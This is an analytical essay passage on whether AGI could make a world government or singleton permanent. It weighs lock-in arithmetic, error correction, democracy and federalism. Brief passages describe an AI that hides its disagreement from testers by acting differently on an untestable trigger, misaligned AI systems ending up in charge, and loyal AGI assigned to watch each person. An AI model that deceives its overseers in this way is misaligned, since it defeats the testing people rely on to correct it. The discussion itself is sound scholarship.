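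Digital storage would stop such a record from decaying. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a stored digit becomes corrupted between one check and the next. If the institution keeps three copies and restores whatever the majority says, the digit is lost only when at least two copies fail together:

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 \approx 0.0003$$

With five copies the chance falls to about 0.00001, and each further pair of copies reduces it about thirtyfold. Modern codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage. Running each part of a calculation on several machines and taking the most common answer can protect it in a similar way. A program with *w* operations then needs a total number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is practical even for very long programs.

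The calculations hold only if the copies fail independently, but a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the Earth, and eventually on other planets, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

Engineers call these methods error correction, but they correct only departures from the original. If the founders made a mistake, every copy preserves it.

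### Carrying them out

The institution must then act on its goal without gradually abandoning it. Human officials are unreliable for this because they have desires of their own. AI systems might be worse, because nobody yet knows how to ensure that a capable AI pursues the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem). Finnveden and colleagues reply that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem. It would need only human-level systems, and their goals would not have to match its own perfectly. It could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could stop anyone else from running faster and less trustworthy systems.

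Even an aligned system has to keep learning about the world, and new experience could shift its values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. The institution could regularly reset its systems to an earlier state that it had tested. For an important decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original mind, tell each the facts in a different order, and see whether they agreed. It could also have copies that had learned little supervise those that had learned a lot.

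These precautions work best against random drift. If one copy in a hundred goes astray for reasons of its own, the others will outvote it. But if a good argument against the founders' goal convinces every copy that hears it, voting will not protect the goal. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution worried enough about this could keep its systems away from such arguments, and could even halt philosophy altogether. At the extreme, it could also halt technological development so that it never faced a situation the founders hadn't considered.

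Finnveden and colleagues allow that all institutions that keep thinking hard about ethics might eventually reach similar conclusions, wherever they started. If so, bad founding values would last only in an institution that refused to think about them. A singleton could therefore make a mistake permanent by treating every doubt about its founders as a malfunction, even without bad luck or corruption.

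Testing could miss an AI that secretly disagreed with the institution, because the AI might behave well except when it saw something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Finnveden and colleagues hope that tools for reading an AI's internal computations would expose such plans, but they are very uncertain how readable future systems will be. If alignment fails altogether, they think misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up in charge than human politics is to carry on as before. Those systems might make permanent mistakes of their own.

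### Surviving disasters and enemies

Finally, the institution must survive threats from outside. The philosopher Toby Ord has estimated the existential risk from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a million years. A civilisation run by machines could have a better chance. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten people mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills the plants they rely on for food. Machines wouldn't need food and could run on nuclear power until the dust settled. The Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or so, which leaves plenty of time to move elsewhere.

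Human enemies might be cheaper to control than one would expect. Finnveden and colleagues note that, at the extreme, a dominant institution could replace the entire population with loyal AI systems. Less drastically, it could assign a loyal AGI to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 per person a year. Computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade. Even at the slowest of these rates, the cost would fall to about $2,400 a year after twenty years.

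They doubt that a dominant institution would need to go so far. It would have to stop people from building weapons that could threaten it and from leaving to found a rival civilisation in space, but if its machines were truly loyal, it could probably let everybody else say what they liked. They worry more about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage to a centralised system that it could not do to many separate ones.

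The institution could keep the same goal as it spread through space, even if its colonies were too far apart to govern one another. Each colony could carry an exact copy of the goal, along with rules for settling differences if two colonies later met. The founders' mistake would then spread to every colony without central enforcement. The main exception is alien civilisations, which might be as strong as the institution or stronger, but we probably won't meet any for billions of years.

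Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid, and the argument about faithful execution somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it met no aliens, but the arguments more robustly support a probability of at least 20%.

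This is a very confident claim about something nobody has tried. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs an average risk of failure below one in a million per year. A regime that lasts a century on average has a risk of about 1% a year, more than ten thousand times higher. The paper explains well why the familiar causes of failure might disappear, but it can't show that there are no unfamiliar ones, and even an extremely rare one would be enough to bring the chance of lasting a million years below half.

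### From ten years to forever

A regime could solve some of these problems after it took power. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can expect to stay in office for ten years. They use that time to secure their rule for the next twenty years, and those twenty to secure it for the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If he is right, the decisive moment could come long before anyone builds a permanent institution.

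Longer terms aren't enough, however. If the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each stage, they have only a 35% chance of getting through ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and they are certain to lose power eventually. The risk of losing power has to shrink from stage to stage. If it starts at 10% and halves each time, the chance that they never lose power is about 81%. So the idea depends on whether leaders who are already secure can keep making themselves more secure.

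A singleton's leaders would probably want to make their rule permanent, because staying in power would help them promote almost any goal. Even people who dislike permanent rule have a reason to entrench their own values, because otherwise a fascist movement might one day entrench its own. Finnveden and colleagues add that AGI could speed up politics so much that a human leader would face centuries' worth of wars and inventions in a single lifetime. Leaders might build very stable institutions just to survive, and then find that making them last indefinitely took little more effort.

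MacAskill expects such a regime to look less like a police state than most people imagine. If most new minds are AI systems, their makers can choose what those minds prefer, and parents may eventually be able to do the same for their children. A dictator wouldn't need to spy on a population designed to be content. Religious zealots could also remove their own ability to doubt, and social pressure might lead many ordinary people to lock in the opinions that were respectable at the time. Correcting a mistake usually starts with somebody noticing it and complaining, which nobody in such a society would do.

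The early leaders could also be worse than average. MacAskill argues that people who win a struggle for world power are more likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic. A dictator could still reflect and give up power, but would not have to listen to anyone who disagreed.

He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Some of the worst outcomes could also become impossible, so a narrower range isn't necessarily worse.

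Others have tried to estimate the risk of permanent tyranny directly. In another extract from his essay, published on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5% probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the risk at less than 1%, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Both figures are educated guesses, but even the lower one is not obviously small enough to ignore when the loss could last for a million years.

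### The arithmetic of a state with no exit

A small risk also becomes a large one when repeated often enough. Finnveden and colleagues observe that if a society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanently stable state, which mathematicians call an absorbing state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually.

Suppose a decentralised world has a 1% chance per century of turning into a singleton that never ends. The chance that it is still decentralised after 100 centuries is

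$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

If a decentralised world has a 1% chance of becoming a permanent singleton each century, the chance that it is still decentralised after 1,000 centuries is about one in 23,000. A permanent singleton has to arise only once, so a decentralised world must avoid becoming one in every century.

The result changes a great deal if singletons can end. Let *s* be the chance per century that a decentralised world becomes a singleton and *r* the chance per century that a singleton breaks up. In the long run, the probability of finding the world decentralised settles at

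$$\frac{r}{s+r}$$

If both chances are 1%, the long-run split is even. The table keeps *s* at 1% and starts from a decentralised world.

| Chance per century that a singleton ends | Decentralised after 100 centuries | After 1,000 centuries | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 39% | 9% | 9% |
| 1% | 57% | 50% | 50% |

Whether singletons are permanent or last 100,000 years on average makes hardly any difference over the first 10,000 years, but an enormous difference over longer periods. So the claim that AGI could make institutions last for millions of years matters much more to people who think about the very long run than to those who don't.

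The world could still end up in a permanent singleton even if most singletons were temporary. If only one new singleton in ten lasted forever and the rest soon fell apart, the chance of entering a permanent one would be about 0.1% per century. The world would have a 90% chance of avoiding one for 100 centuries, but only a 37% chance for 1,000. Caplan's estimate of 5% per thousand years is about 0.5% per century, although he counts only totalitarian governments and requires them to last only a thousand years.

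The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the risk stays constant. If the risk started at 1% per century and halved every century, the chance of remaining decentralised forever would be about 98%. But something would have to push the risk down and keep it down, such as overwhelming advantages for defence or a treaty that nobody could break. Finnveden and colleagues say that if the world ever became permanently unlikely to settle into a lasting state, some stabilisation must already have taken place. By that reasoning, a world that was permanently safe from singletons would have locked in its own decentralisation.

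The arithmetic also doesn't depend on whether the singleton is good, so a world that drifted into a permanent democratic republic would count as absorbed, just as one that fell to a tyrant would.

### Has anyone ever been dominant enough?

The paper's third step relies on a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. Goldstein and Salib object that no such institution has ever existed. They think the important question is how one could arise, and that Finnveden and colleagues say too little about it. Liberal democracies hold regular elections, divide power between branches of government and protect individual rights, partly to stop anybody from becoming dominant. If AGI emerges in these countries, Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why citizens would agree to set up a permanent authority. Groups that want to strike a bargain can already use contracts, elections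 and legislation, which bind them for shorter periods, and they might well prefer these to an agreement that machines enforce forever.

They also doubt that the machines would be so obedient. AI agents might have their own goals and come into conflict with the leaders they served, as human supporters do. Poor AI agents might even demand redistribution.

The historical point is weaker than it seems because, as Finnveden and colleagues note, world government has only recently become technologically feasible, so we can infer little about the future from its absence so far. Britain in 1850 could not have governed the whole world even if every other country had surrendered. The point about institutions is stronger, but it concerns how likely lock-in is, and Finnveden and colleagues mostly claim only that lock-in is possible.

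Elections and courts also restrain power within a country much more than between countries. A democracy could become dominant abroad while remaining free at home, and a dictatorship might develop AGI first. MacAskill expects that one country or alliance would probably pull far ahead, because AI would make growth accelerate. If two countries are on the same path, one a year behind the other, and their capabilities double every year, the leader is always twice as strong. If AI shortens the doubling time to a month, the same one-year lead makes it about 4,000 times as strong. This assumes that the follower can't steal or copy the leader's technology, though countries have often done so.

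Lock-in may also not need a dominant institution. Finnveden and colleagues assume one because it makes the case easier to argue, but they think values might stabilise on their own once people stopped dying, inventions ran out, and anyone could build AI systems that pursued any goal equally well. Elections would not necessarily prevent this, because the same long-lived voters might keep making the same choices. Goldstein and Salib are right that institutions will largely determine whether a dominant power arises, but they are less convincing when they suggest that existing institutions would be enough to stop one.

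### Would a world government decay?

Kant thought a universal monarchy could not last, because its laws would weaken with distance until it fell into anarchy. He also expected differences of language and religion to keep peoples apart, however much each ruler wanted to dominate the rest.

In Kant's day, a distant governor could ignore the capital for months before anybody found out. Modern communications have removed most of that delay on Earth, and Finnveden and colleagues point out that the Chinese government already administers nearly a fifth of humanity. AI officials who shared one goal would have less reason to defy the centre than human governors did. Kant's argument still applies to a world government that depends on human officials and their loyalty, which might well fall apart along the lines of language and religion he described.

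Hanson gives a reason for decay that does not depend on distance. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, he asks whether a world government would keep improving, as open industries tend to, or get worse with age, as many things do. His clearest example is software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, its parts become more entangled and each further change becomes harder. Tidying up helps for a while, but programmers nearly always end up replacing the program with a new one. Legal systems become tangled in a similar way, although Justinian simplified Roman law and Napoleon later adapted the result. Hanson also notes that many fields, from medicine to finance and aviation, have already converged on similar policies worldwide because officials are reluctant to stray far from what their foreign colleagues think.

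He presents this as a neglected risk and an open question, not as a prediction. Some of his own evidence counts against it. Older firms grow more slowly than younger ones, but their chance of dying in a given year does not seem to rise with age.

States may not become more secure as they age. Hanson cites a survival analysis of premodern states by Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023), which found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. To reach lock-in escape velocity, MacAskill's leaders would need each period in power to make the next one safer. If the finding carried over to a world government, it would count heavily against their reaching it. But premodern states had neighbours waiting to exploit their weakness, rulers who died, and soldiers who could change sides, and a singleton with loyal machines would have removed these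 dangers.

Resetting AI systems to an earlier version would not obviously solve the problem Hanson describes. Programs become tangled because their users keep demanding changes, and a government that adapts to a changing world would face the same demands. It could avoid them by preventing change, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest, but then it would stagnate instead of decaying. A singleton could prevent change for a long time because it would have no rivals forcing it to adapt, as other states do.

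Decay also does not necessarily correct mistakes. A tangled program is hardest to change in the years before its owners replace it. Similarly, a decaying world government could become less able to fix its mistakes while remaining strong enough to stop anyone else from fixing them. A decaying firm's customers can go elsewhere, but the subjects of a world government would have to wait for it to collapse. If it collapsed, many people might die, and the survivors might build another one. Kant and Hanson give some reason to doubt that a singleton would last for millions of years, but a mistake that lasted five hundred years and ended in anarchy would still be serious, particularly if the government had made irreversible decisions in the meantime.

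### Is competition already a lock-in?

Some supporters of world government reply that the present order is already locked in, and that a world government would free us from it. They argue that states keep competing for power and resources because any state that stops risks conquest. All states would be safer under an authority that could guarantee their security, but no powerful state will hand over its power to create one. So states go on building ever more dangerous weapons, although hardly anyone wants the result.

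The argument is right that rivalry between states is very persistent and that no single state can end it. But much else has changed while it has persisted. Governments have abolished legal slavery, colonial empires have broken up, and France and Germany, which fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945, now share a currency. Finnveden and colleagues count a feature as locked in only once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out. Rivalry may come close to meeting that definition, though supporters of world government must think it can end. The future values and rulers of the competing states are still very uncertain, whereas those of a permanent singleton might not be.

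The more serious version of this complaint is about extinction, which is also permanent. Suppose a world of rival states has a 1% chance per century of destroying humanity and a 1% chance of becoming a permanent singleton. After 100 centuries, it has only a 13% chance of still being a world of rival states, with about a 43% chance that humanity is extinct and the same chance that a singleton has taken over. Somebody who rejects a singleton because it might be permanent can't assume that rival states would keep the future open. To do that, the states would have to reduce both risks and keep them low.

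Rivals could also make their rule permanent without destroying each other or merging. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be so easy to defend that whoever first settled one could keep it forever. Sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy, and to all the other galaxies within reach, would probably take no more than a few hours of the Sun's total energy output, so the settlers could set off at nearly the same time. Whichever groups were powerful then might divide up almost everything for good. A cruel government in one star system could last as long as a cruel singleton, though it would rule only that system. Its neighbours might see what it was doing but be unable to stop it.

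## Could a singleton be built to correct its own mistakes?

The institution that Finnveden and colleagues imagine would preserve its founders' mistakes. People could instead design a singleton to look for such mistakes. Bostrom doubts that every singleton would be as rigid as a large bureaucracy, and he suggests keeping an "internal ecology" of different societies within it. A machine singleton might increase its internal diversity by using evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variations on a solution and keep the best.

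Provinces could then limit each other's failures in most of the ways that rival states do, and the central government could intervene where a foreign army might once have invaded. But every province would have the same central government. If that government mistakenly banned some line of research worldwide, no province could show what happens without the ban unless it was granted an exemption. Variety among provinces can therefore replace rival states only if the central government can produce enough of it and somebody can judge the results well.

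### What a single authority would have to replace

Part of the case for many powers is that large organisations are often poorly coordinated. They often do badly because headquarters doesn't know what its branches are doing, or because the branches pursue their own interests. Better communications, and AI systems that reliably pursued the goals people gave them, would reduce both problems. Decentralisation might still be better for using local information, as Hayek described, and for exploration, which means trying things whose results nobody knows.

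Of the two, local information looks easier for a singleton to replace. Some internet companies already plan a great deal of economic activity centrally, and a future government could collect and process far more detail than they do. Messages between distant star systems would still take years, but regional centres could handle urgent matters while following the same general aims.

Exploration usually does some harm at first, because most untried alternatives are worse than a policy that already works fairly well. Suppose a policy yields total benefits of 10 a year across ten equal provinces. An untried alternative has a one-in-ten chance of yielding 15 and a nine-in-ten chance of yielding 5. Trying it everywhere for a year loses 4 on average, in return for a one-in-ten chance of gaining 5 in every later year, so it takes eight more years to make up the expected loss. Trying it in one province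 loses only 0.4 on average, which is made up within a year because all ten provinces can adopt the policy if it works. A singleton that expected to last for centuries would have good reason to run either kind of trial, but the provincial one is much better.

A singleton could easily imitate random exploration, such as mutation in evolution, where many small and mostly independent changes occur and a few are useful. Directed exploration is harder to imitate. An entrepreneur or scientist may spend years on an idea that everyone else thinks is bad, and can make discoveries that random changes almost never would. If an invention needs ten steps with ten choices each, blind guessing succeeds once in ten billion attempts, while someone whose theory narrows each step to two choices succeeds about once in a thousand.

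Big companies struggle to develop risky new products internally. A new product may take sales from an old one, and managers are reluctant to give a venture's founders a large enough stake to justify the gamble. Managers also tend to cancel good ideas early, because many look bad for years. AI managers with no bonuses or careers to protect might avoid the conflict of interest, but they would still have to decide how long to keep funding an idea that looked bad. A singleton could also save some effort that a decentralised world wastes, since independent inventors often duplicate each other's work or unknowingly repeat each other's failures.

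These arguments make it plausible that a singleton with very advanced technology could explore as well as many independent powers could. But they are an extrapolation, and companies and governments have so far mostly failed to match the variety of the world outside them.

### A league inside one system

AlphaStar, a program from the AI company DeepMind, is a good example of useful competition under a single designer. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. StarCraft II is a computer game in which players build bases and armies. A program that learns only by playing against itself can keep cycling through the same strategies, because A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. The researchers therefore created a league of almost 900 players over 44 days, with twelve agents learning at a time.

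The three main agents tried to beat every agent in the league. Three "main exploiters" played only to find weaknesses in the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. The exploiters didn't have to be good players in general. The system periodically reset them to their starting state, partly to keep the league diverse.

In half of their training games, the main agents played past opponents that the system chose according to how hard they were to beat. If *x* is an agent's chance of beating an opponent, the system gave that opponent a weight of

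$$f(x) = (1-x)^p$$

where a larger *p* concentrates more games on the hardest opponents. With *p* set to 2, opponents that an agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time would receive about 1%, 23% and 76% of these games. The agent therefore spent most of its time on the opponents that exposed its mistakes.

The critics made a large difference. In a simplified test, main agents trained without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Under the usual Elo formula, the strongest version would score about 84% against the weakest. The finished AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. According to a later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, exploiters with specific goals are much better at finding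 weaknesses than AlphaStar's undirected ones. This suggests that a central designer can improve directed exploration too.

But much of AlphaStar's variety came from outside the league. Its agents began by imitating 971,000 recorded games between people, and rewards for following human strategies kept them from forgetting unusual ones. In the simplified test, agents trained without human data reached a rating of only 149. Vinyals and colleagues explain that an agent that had learned to fight with ground units was very unlikely to discover good air tactics by chance, because building aircraft and using them badly would make it do worse at first. A singleton could draw on the history of the societies that preceded it, but it would have no other civilisation to imitate.

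StarCraft also has clear results. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so when a main agent loses to an exploiter, the failure is not open to dispute. Governments rarely get such clear results. If a province with shorter working hours becomes poorer but happier, somebody has to decide whether its experiment succeeded.

### Many options and one judge

A singleton could run thousands of experiments and learn little if a single evaluator judged them all. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the evaluator has a blind spot that makes it reject every version of some valuable reform. Running a hundred trials instead of one doesn't reduce this risk, because the evaluator rejects all hundred for the same reason. With three evaluators, any of whom can keep the reform alive, the chance that all three reject it is

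$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

provided their blind spots are independent. If there is a 20% chance that all three simply share one judgement, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the figure rises to about 8%.

Letting any one evaluator approve a project also lets more bad projects through, as in the polyarchies of Sah and Stiglitz. This rule therefore suits only trials that people can end without lasting harm.

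China has tested part of this idea through the policy experiments it has run since 1980, which are among the most systematic in history. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, found that most took place in favourable locations. An earlier version of the paper found that more than 80% of experiments favoured more economically developed areas, and attributed much of this to misaligned incentives. Local politicians also put more resources into the experiments than they could sustain once a policy applied nationwide. The central government did not fully allow for either bias, and Wang and Yang conclude that this distorted the national policies that followed.

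Such errors add up. Suppose a policy would raise a typical region's growth by one percentage point. If the trial region was going to grow one point faster anyway, and its officials' extra effort adds another point, the government will measure a gain of three. The policy might still be worth adopting, but the government would probably choose it over a rival policy that yields two points and was tested fairly.

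Wang and Yang also say that China's institutions made experiments possible on an unparalleled scale. This supports the claim that one government can produce a lot of variety. The difficulty was in interpreting the results, and a singleton could not compare itself with foreign countries, as China could.

AI administrators with no ambitions might report results more honestly. But if they all shared the centre's goals, they would also be more likely to share its mistakes. The technology that would solve a singleton's coordination problems could therefore remove the disagreement it needs to notice errors. A centre also chooses what to measure based on its current view of the world, so its statistics may leave out the evidence that would show it is wrong.

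A singleton could partly protect itself by choosing some experiments by lottery, including ones it thought it had good reason to reject, but this is slow. If one excellent idea were among a thousand rejected ones, and the singleton retried two of them at random each year, reaching the excellent one would take about 250 years on average. Even then, an evaluator with the original blind spot might reject it again.

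Several evaluators would work better than one if they had separate sources of information and different ideas about what counts as success. The centre must not be able to dismiss them or cut off their funding when it dislikes their conclusions. They also need the power to make the centre change course, because a committee that only writes critical reports can't correct a government that ignores them.

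### Can a singleton be overruled?

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, including threats from inside. Evaluators who can overrule the centre seem to be such a threat. If the centre could abolish them at will, they would protect people only while it remained benevolent, but if it couldn't, it would not seem to be supreme.

The answer depends on what counts as the singleton. A court can overrule a president without ending the state, because the state's highest authority is the whole constitutional system, which includes both of them. A democratic world republic, which Bostrom counts as a possible singleton, could work the same way. Voters could remove every official while the republic kept its power to stop a province from leaving or raising an army. If an evaluator could dissolve the republic or lead a group of provinces out of it, the world would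 have several independent powers, at least potentially.

A singleton could correct its own mistakes, but only if no single office inside it is supreme. Much of its safety would come, as in a decentralised world, from people who disagree and have the power to act on their disagreement. It would also have to balance the risk that its parts break away if they differ too much against the risk that they stop exploring if it reunites them too often. It would still struggle to correct a mistake that all its parts shared, because there would be no outsiders to point it out.

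### Removing bad rulers

Political philosophers have worked on a practical version of this problem for much longer. In *From the archives*, an Economist article restating his theory of democracy, Karl Popper (1988) complains that thinkers from Plato to Marx asked who should rule instead of how to arrange a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed. He wrote in Der Spiegel (1987) that there are only two forms of state, those in which people can do this and those in which they cannot.

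Popper called the dismissal of governments by majority vote a very imperfect procedure, but the best anybody had invented. He did not think that majorities are usually right. Goldstein and Salib add that voters need only be able to tell when things are going badly, which is much easier than knowing the best policy in advance.

Voters need little skill to keep bad government from lasting. Suppose half of all new governments are bad, and that every five years voters dismiss a bad government with 80% probability and a good one with 40%. In the long run, bad governments hold office a third of the time. Each election has a 60% chance of leaving a bad government in office, either the same one or a new one, so the chance that bad government outlasts ten elections is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If voters decided by tossing a coin, bad governments would hold office half the time, but the chance of one bad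 spell outlasting ten elections would still be only about 6%. If nobody could remove a bad ruler, he would stay in power for all fifty years unless he died.

Goldstein and Salib argue that democracy's ability to correct errors becomes more valuable as the future becomes more uncertain and lock-in becomes easier. In their view, long-lived dictators could entrench bad policies for much longer than dictators can now. This seems right about the value of elections, but elections can limit a bad government's time in office only if it cannot cancel them, and easier lock-in makes them easier to cancel. If each bad government in the example had a 5% chance per term of ending elections for good, elections would have only about a 20% chance of surviving for 500 years.

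Popper also preferred two large parties to many small ones. When one party governs alone, voters know whom to blame, and election day can be a "Day of Judgment". Under proportional representation, several parties usually share power, and a party that loses votes may stay in government by finding a new partner. This weakness might be extreme in a world government that had to include every major region or bloc. Its members could always blame one another, and voters might find it almost impossible to remove them all. But a world government with only two parties might leave large minorities permanently without power and with nowhere else to go.

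### Democracy as a way to change institutions

In *The Priority of Democracy*, the political scientists Knight and Johnson (2011) defend democracy as the best way of deciding how to make decisions. A society might leave bread to markets, drug safety to experts and criminal trials to courts, but people need some way to notice when one of these arrangements stops working and replace it. Cosma Shalizi argues in a review of the book that a society has to keep trying new institutions, because nobody can know in advance which will suit a problem, and that it needs further institutions to monitor these experiments and decide when to stop them.

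In *Defending The Priority of Democracy* (2013), a reply to critics, Knight and Johnson regard democracy as a way to organise disagreement, so they don't expect a vote to produce consensus. They stress that the losing side has a reason to watch how the winning policy works and to demand another decision if it goes badly. A democratic singleton would thus have critics whom the centre didn't appoint.

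Their example is the AIDS crisis of the 1980s. Activists from ACT UP and other groups challenged the American health agencies over how they tested and approved antiviral drugs. The activists persuaded officials and scientists to change the procedures without trying to take over the research. They were outside evaluators who understood something the experts had undervalued, and they had enough political freedom to make themselves heard.

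In *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy*, the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2013) accepts the core of this argument but worries, among other things, that a democracy might vote to abolish itself. Knight and Johnson concede the risk, but reply that such a vote would hardly be unanimous and that the losers would have the right and the motive to challenge it. That is reassuring where the losers can still organise, but a singleton with loyal machines could stop them. If it had also designed most of its citizens to be content, there might be very few people who wanted to challenge the vote.

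### Provinces, amendments and expiry dates

Federalism gives different regions different laws, so people can compare the results. Goldstein and Salib imagine a civilisation spread through space under a hierarchy of federations, in which the widest levels impose the fewest rules. This limits the damage from a mistake at the top because the top decides less. People could also leave a bad local government. But the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* points out that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a world government. It also predicts that voters would know even less about a world government than about a national one, which would make elections a weaker substitute for leaving.

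Rules for amending a constitution let people correct mistakes in the system itself. Most constitutions require more than a simple majority for amendments, to prevent a temporary majority from abolishing elections or the rights of its opponents. But if an amendment needs two-thirds of the vote, 34% of voters can also keep a bad clause in force indefinitely. Popper noted that requiring a special majority doesn't fully protect democracy either, because it still provides a legal way to abolish it. He thought no majority, however large, should have that right. An unamendable ban on abolishing democracy would be a deliberate lock-in, though of a rule that keeps other things open to change.

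Future technology could make entrenched rules more necessary. Goldstein and Salib warn that whoever could afford to create the most AI voters might buy an election. They suggest limits that ordinary majorities could not repeal, either on the AI share of the vote or on how fast AI systems may reproduce. If the drafters of such rules misjudged which AI systems deserved a vote, the excluded systems would have the least power to correct the mistake, despite having the best reason to complain.

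Expiry dates address a different weakness, that bad institutions often survive because nobody can agree on a replacement. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI gains such a large lead that it becomes a world government in practice. The paper proposes that a coalition of democratic countries run the project under a temporary agreement, with a binding commitment to renegotiate it after some years. The founders of Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, accepted a similar arrangement. People could design a permanent system later, with more knowledge and the help of advanced AI.

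Forethought prefers several governments to one because if one became authoritarian, the others could oppose it. It would also fix each country's share of the votes, since otherwise a country might gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, digital or biological. But it acknowledges that fixed shares could become very disproportionate as populations changed. Regular renegotiation could correct this if the countries that benefited from the old shares were willing to give them up.

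An expiry date makes it harder to keep a bad arrangement by doing nothing. But those in power may refuse to leave when the date arrives, especially if by then they control the only effective army. The agreement would need to specify what happens if the renegotiation fails, and the members would need enough independent power to enforce it. An expiry date also can't undo anything irreversible that the temporary government has done.

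### Hanson's case against competent government

These proposals all try to make central government work better. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson argues that success could be dangerous. He judges government by how much people like having more of it (preference), how well it solves the problems people give it compared with competition (effectiveness), and how well the resulting society survives and reproduces in the biological sense (adaptiveness).

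According to Hanson, governments managed fairly little of life until a few centuries ago, plausibly because they weren't very good at it. Ancient Egypt and China governed more, partly because large irrigation works required coordination. Weak government left room for competition between many groups, which kept most cultures reasonably adaptive. More competent government would let people solve problems with less competition, and harmful cultural changes could then spread further before anything checked them.

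Hanson invented futarchy, a system of government that he hopes would be far more competent than present ones. Voters would choose a measurable goal, and betting markets would predict which policies would best achieve it. If futarchy worked, he expects governments would take on more activities and grow larger, perhaps even into a world government. Societies that chose adaptive goals could then reverse their decline, while those that chose badly would decline faster. He thinks this wider variation would be good in the long run because the adaptive societies would replace the others, though the transition might be painful.

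A singleton could not rely on other societies to replace it if it failed, because there would be only one society at the highest level. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson imagines a world futarchy whose goals are to preserve itself and keep its residents pleased. It might be very good at preventing rivals from arising, while its population remained comfortable but shrank towards extinction.

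This is a serious problem for these methods of correction. Elections mostly test whether people like a government, and policy trials mostly test whether its policies achieve their stated aims. A society could pass both tests for centuries while becoming less able to sustain itself. In a world with many powers, other societies would eventually replace it, whatever its voters and experts thought.

However, adaptiveness alone is a poor guide to which societies should survive, for the same reasons that Bostrom worried about selection. A competent government could also monitor its birth rate or its ability to withstand disasters, and treat a long decline in either as a failure. Hanson himself thinks the most promising remedy for cultural drift may be a futarchy with a long-term goal that could not be met if civilisation collapsed. Its citizens would have to choose that goal while they still cared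 about it, and keep the power to revise it if they chose badly.

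## Is the future better directed by one set of values or by many?

If the citizens choose a bad goal and nobody ever revises it, most of the case made so far for many powers no longer applies, because it relied on somebody noticing a mistake and correcting it. Sharing power might still help, because a bad goal would then direct only part of the future, but it would also prevent a good goal from directing all of it.

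### A ruler's chance and a minority's share

Imagine that one person in ten has good values, whatever those turn out to be, and that resources do good only in the hands of such people. A perfect future has a value of 1 and a worthless one a value of 0. If a single ruler picked at random controls everything, the expected value is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$$

If everyone has an equal share instead, good values are certain to direct a tenth of the resources. As long as value is proportional to resources, that future is also worth 0.1. If resources directed by other values do a little good, worth *b* per unit, both futures are worth 0.1 + 0.9*b, so they are still equal.

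The average outcome is the same with one ruler as with a hundred equal rulers, each picked independently, but the standard deviation falls from 0.3 to 0.03. Somebody who cares only about expected value therefore has no reason to prefer either arrangement. This holds only if value is proportional to resources and groups with different values leave one another alone.

### Is a tenth of the resources worth a tenth of the value?

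If value grew with the square root of resources, a tenth of the resources would be worth about 0.32, and sharing would have about three times the expected value of a single ruler. If good values needed at least half the resources to achieve anything, sharing would be worth nothing, while a single ruler would still have an expected value of 0.1.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which of these is more realistic in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series (2025). They give extinction a value of 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly achieve a value of 1, and call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5, or better than a coin toss between the two. They conclude that mostly great futures are a narrow target, which people would probably miss unless they aimed at it.

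One reason is that a single flaw can ruin an otherwise excellent future. A rich, free and happy society might own digital minds as property, or might fill the galaxy with blissful beings who lack something essential to a good life. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by treating value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the average future is worth only about 0.03 out of a possible 1. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth 0.034.

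Scale is another reason. If value is proportional to resources, a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. To achieve most of the possible value, a society would also have to put most of its resources to almost exactly the best use, since the best uses are probably far better than the rest.

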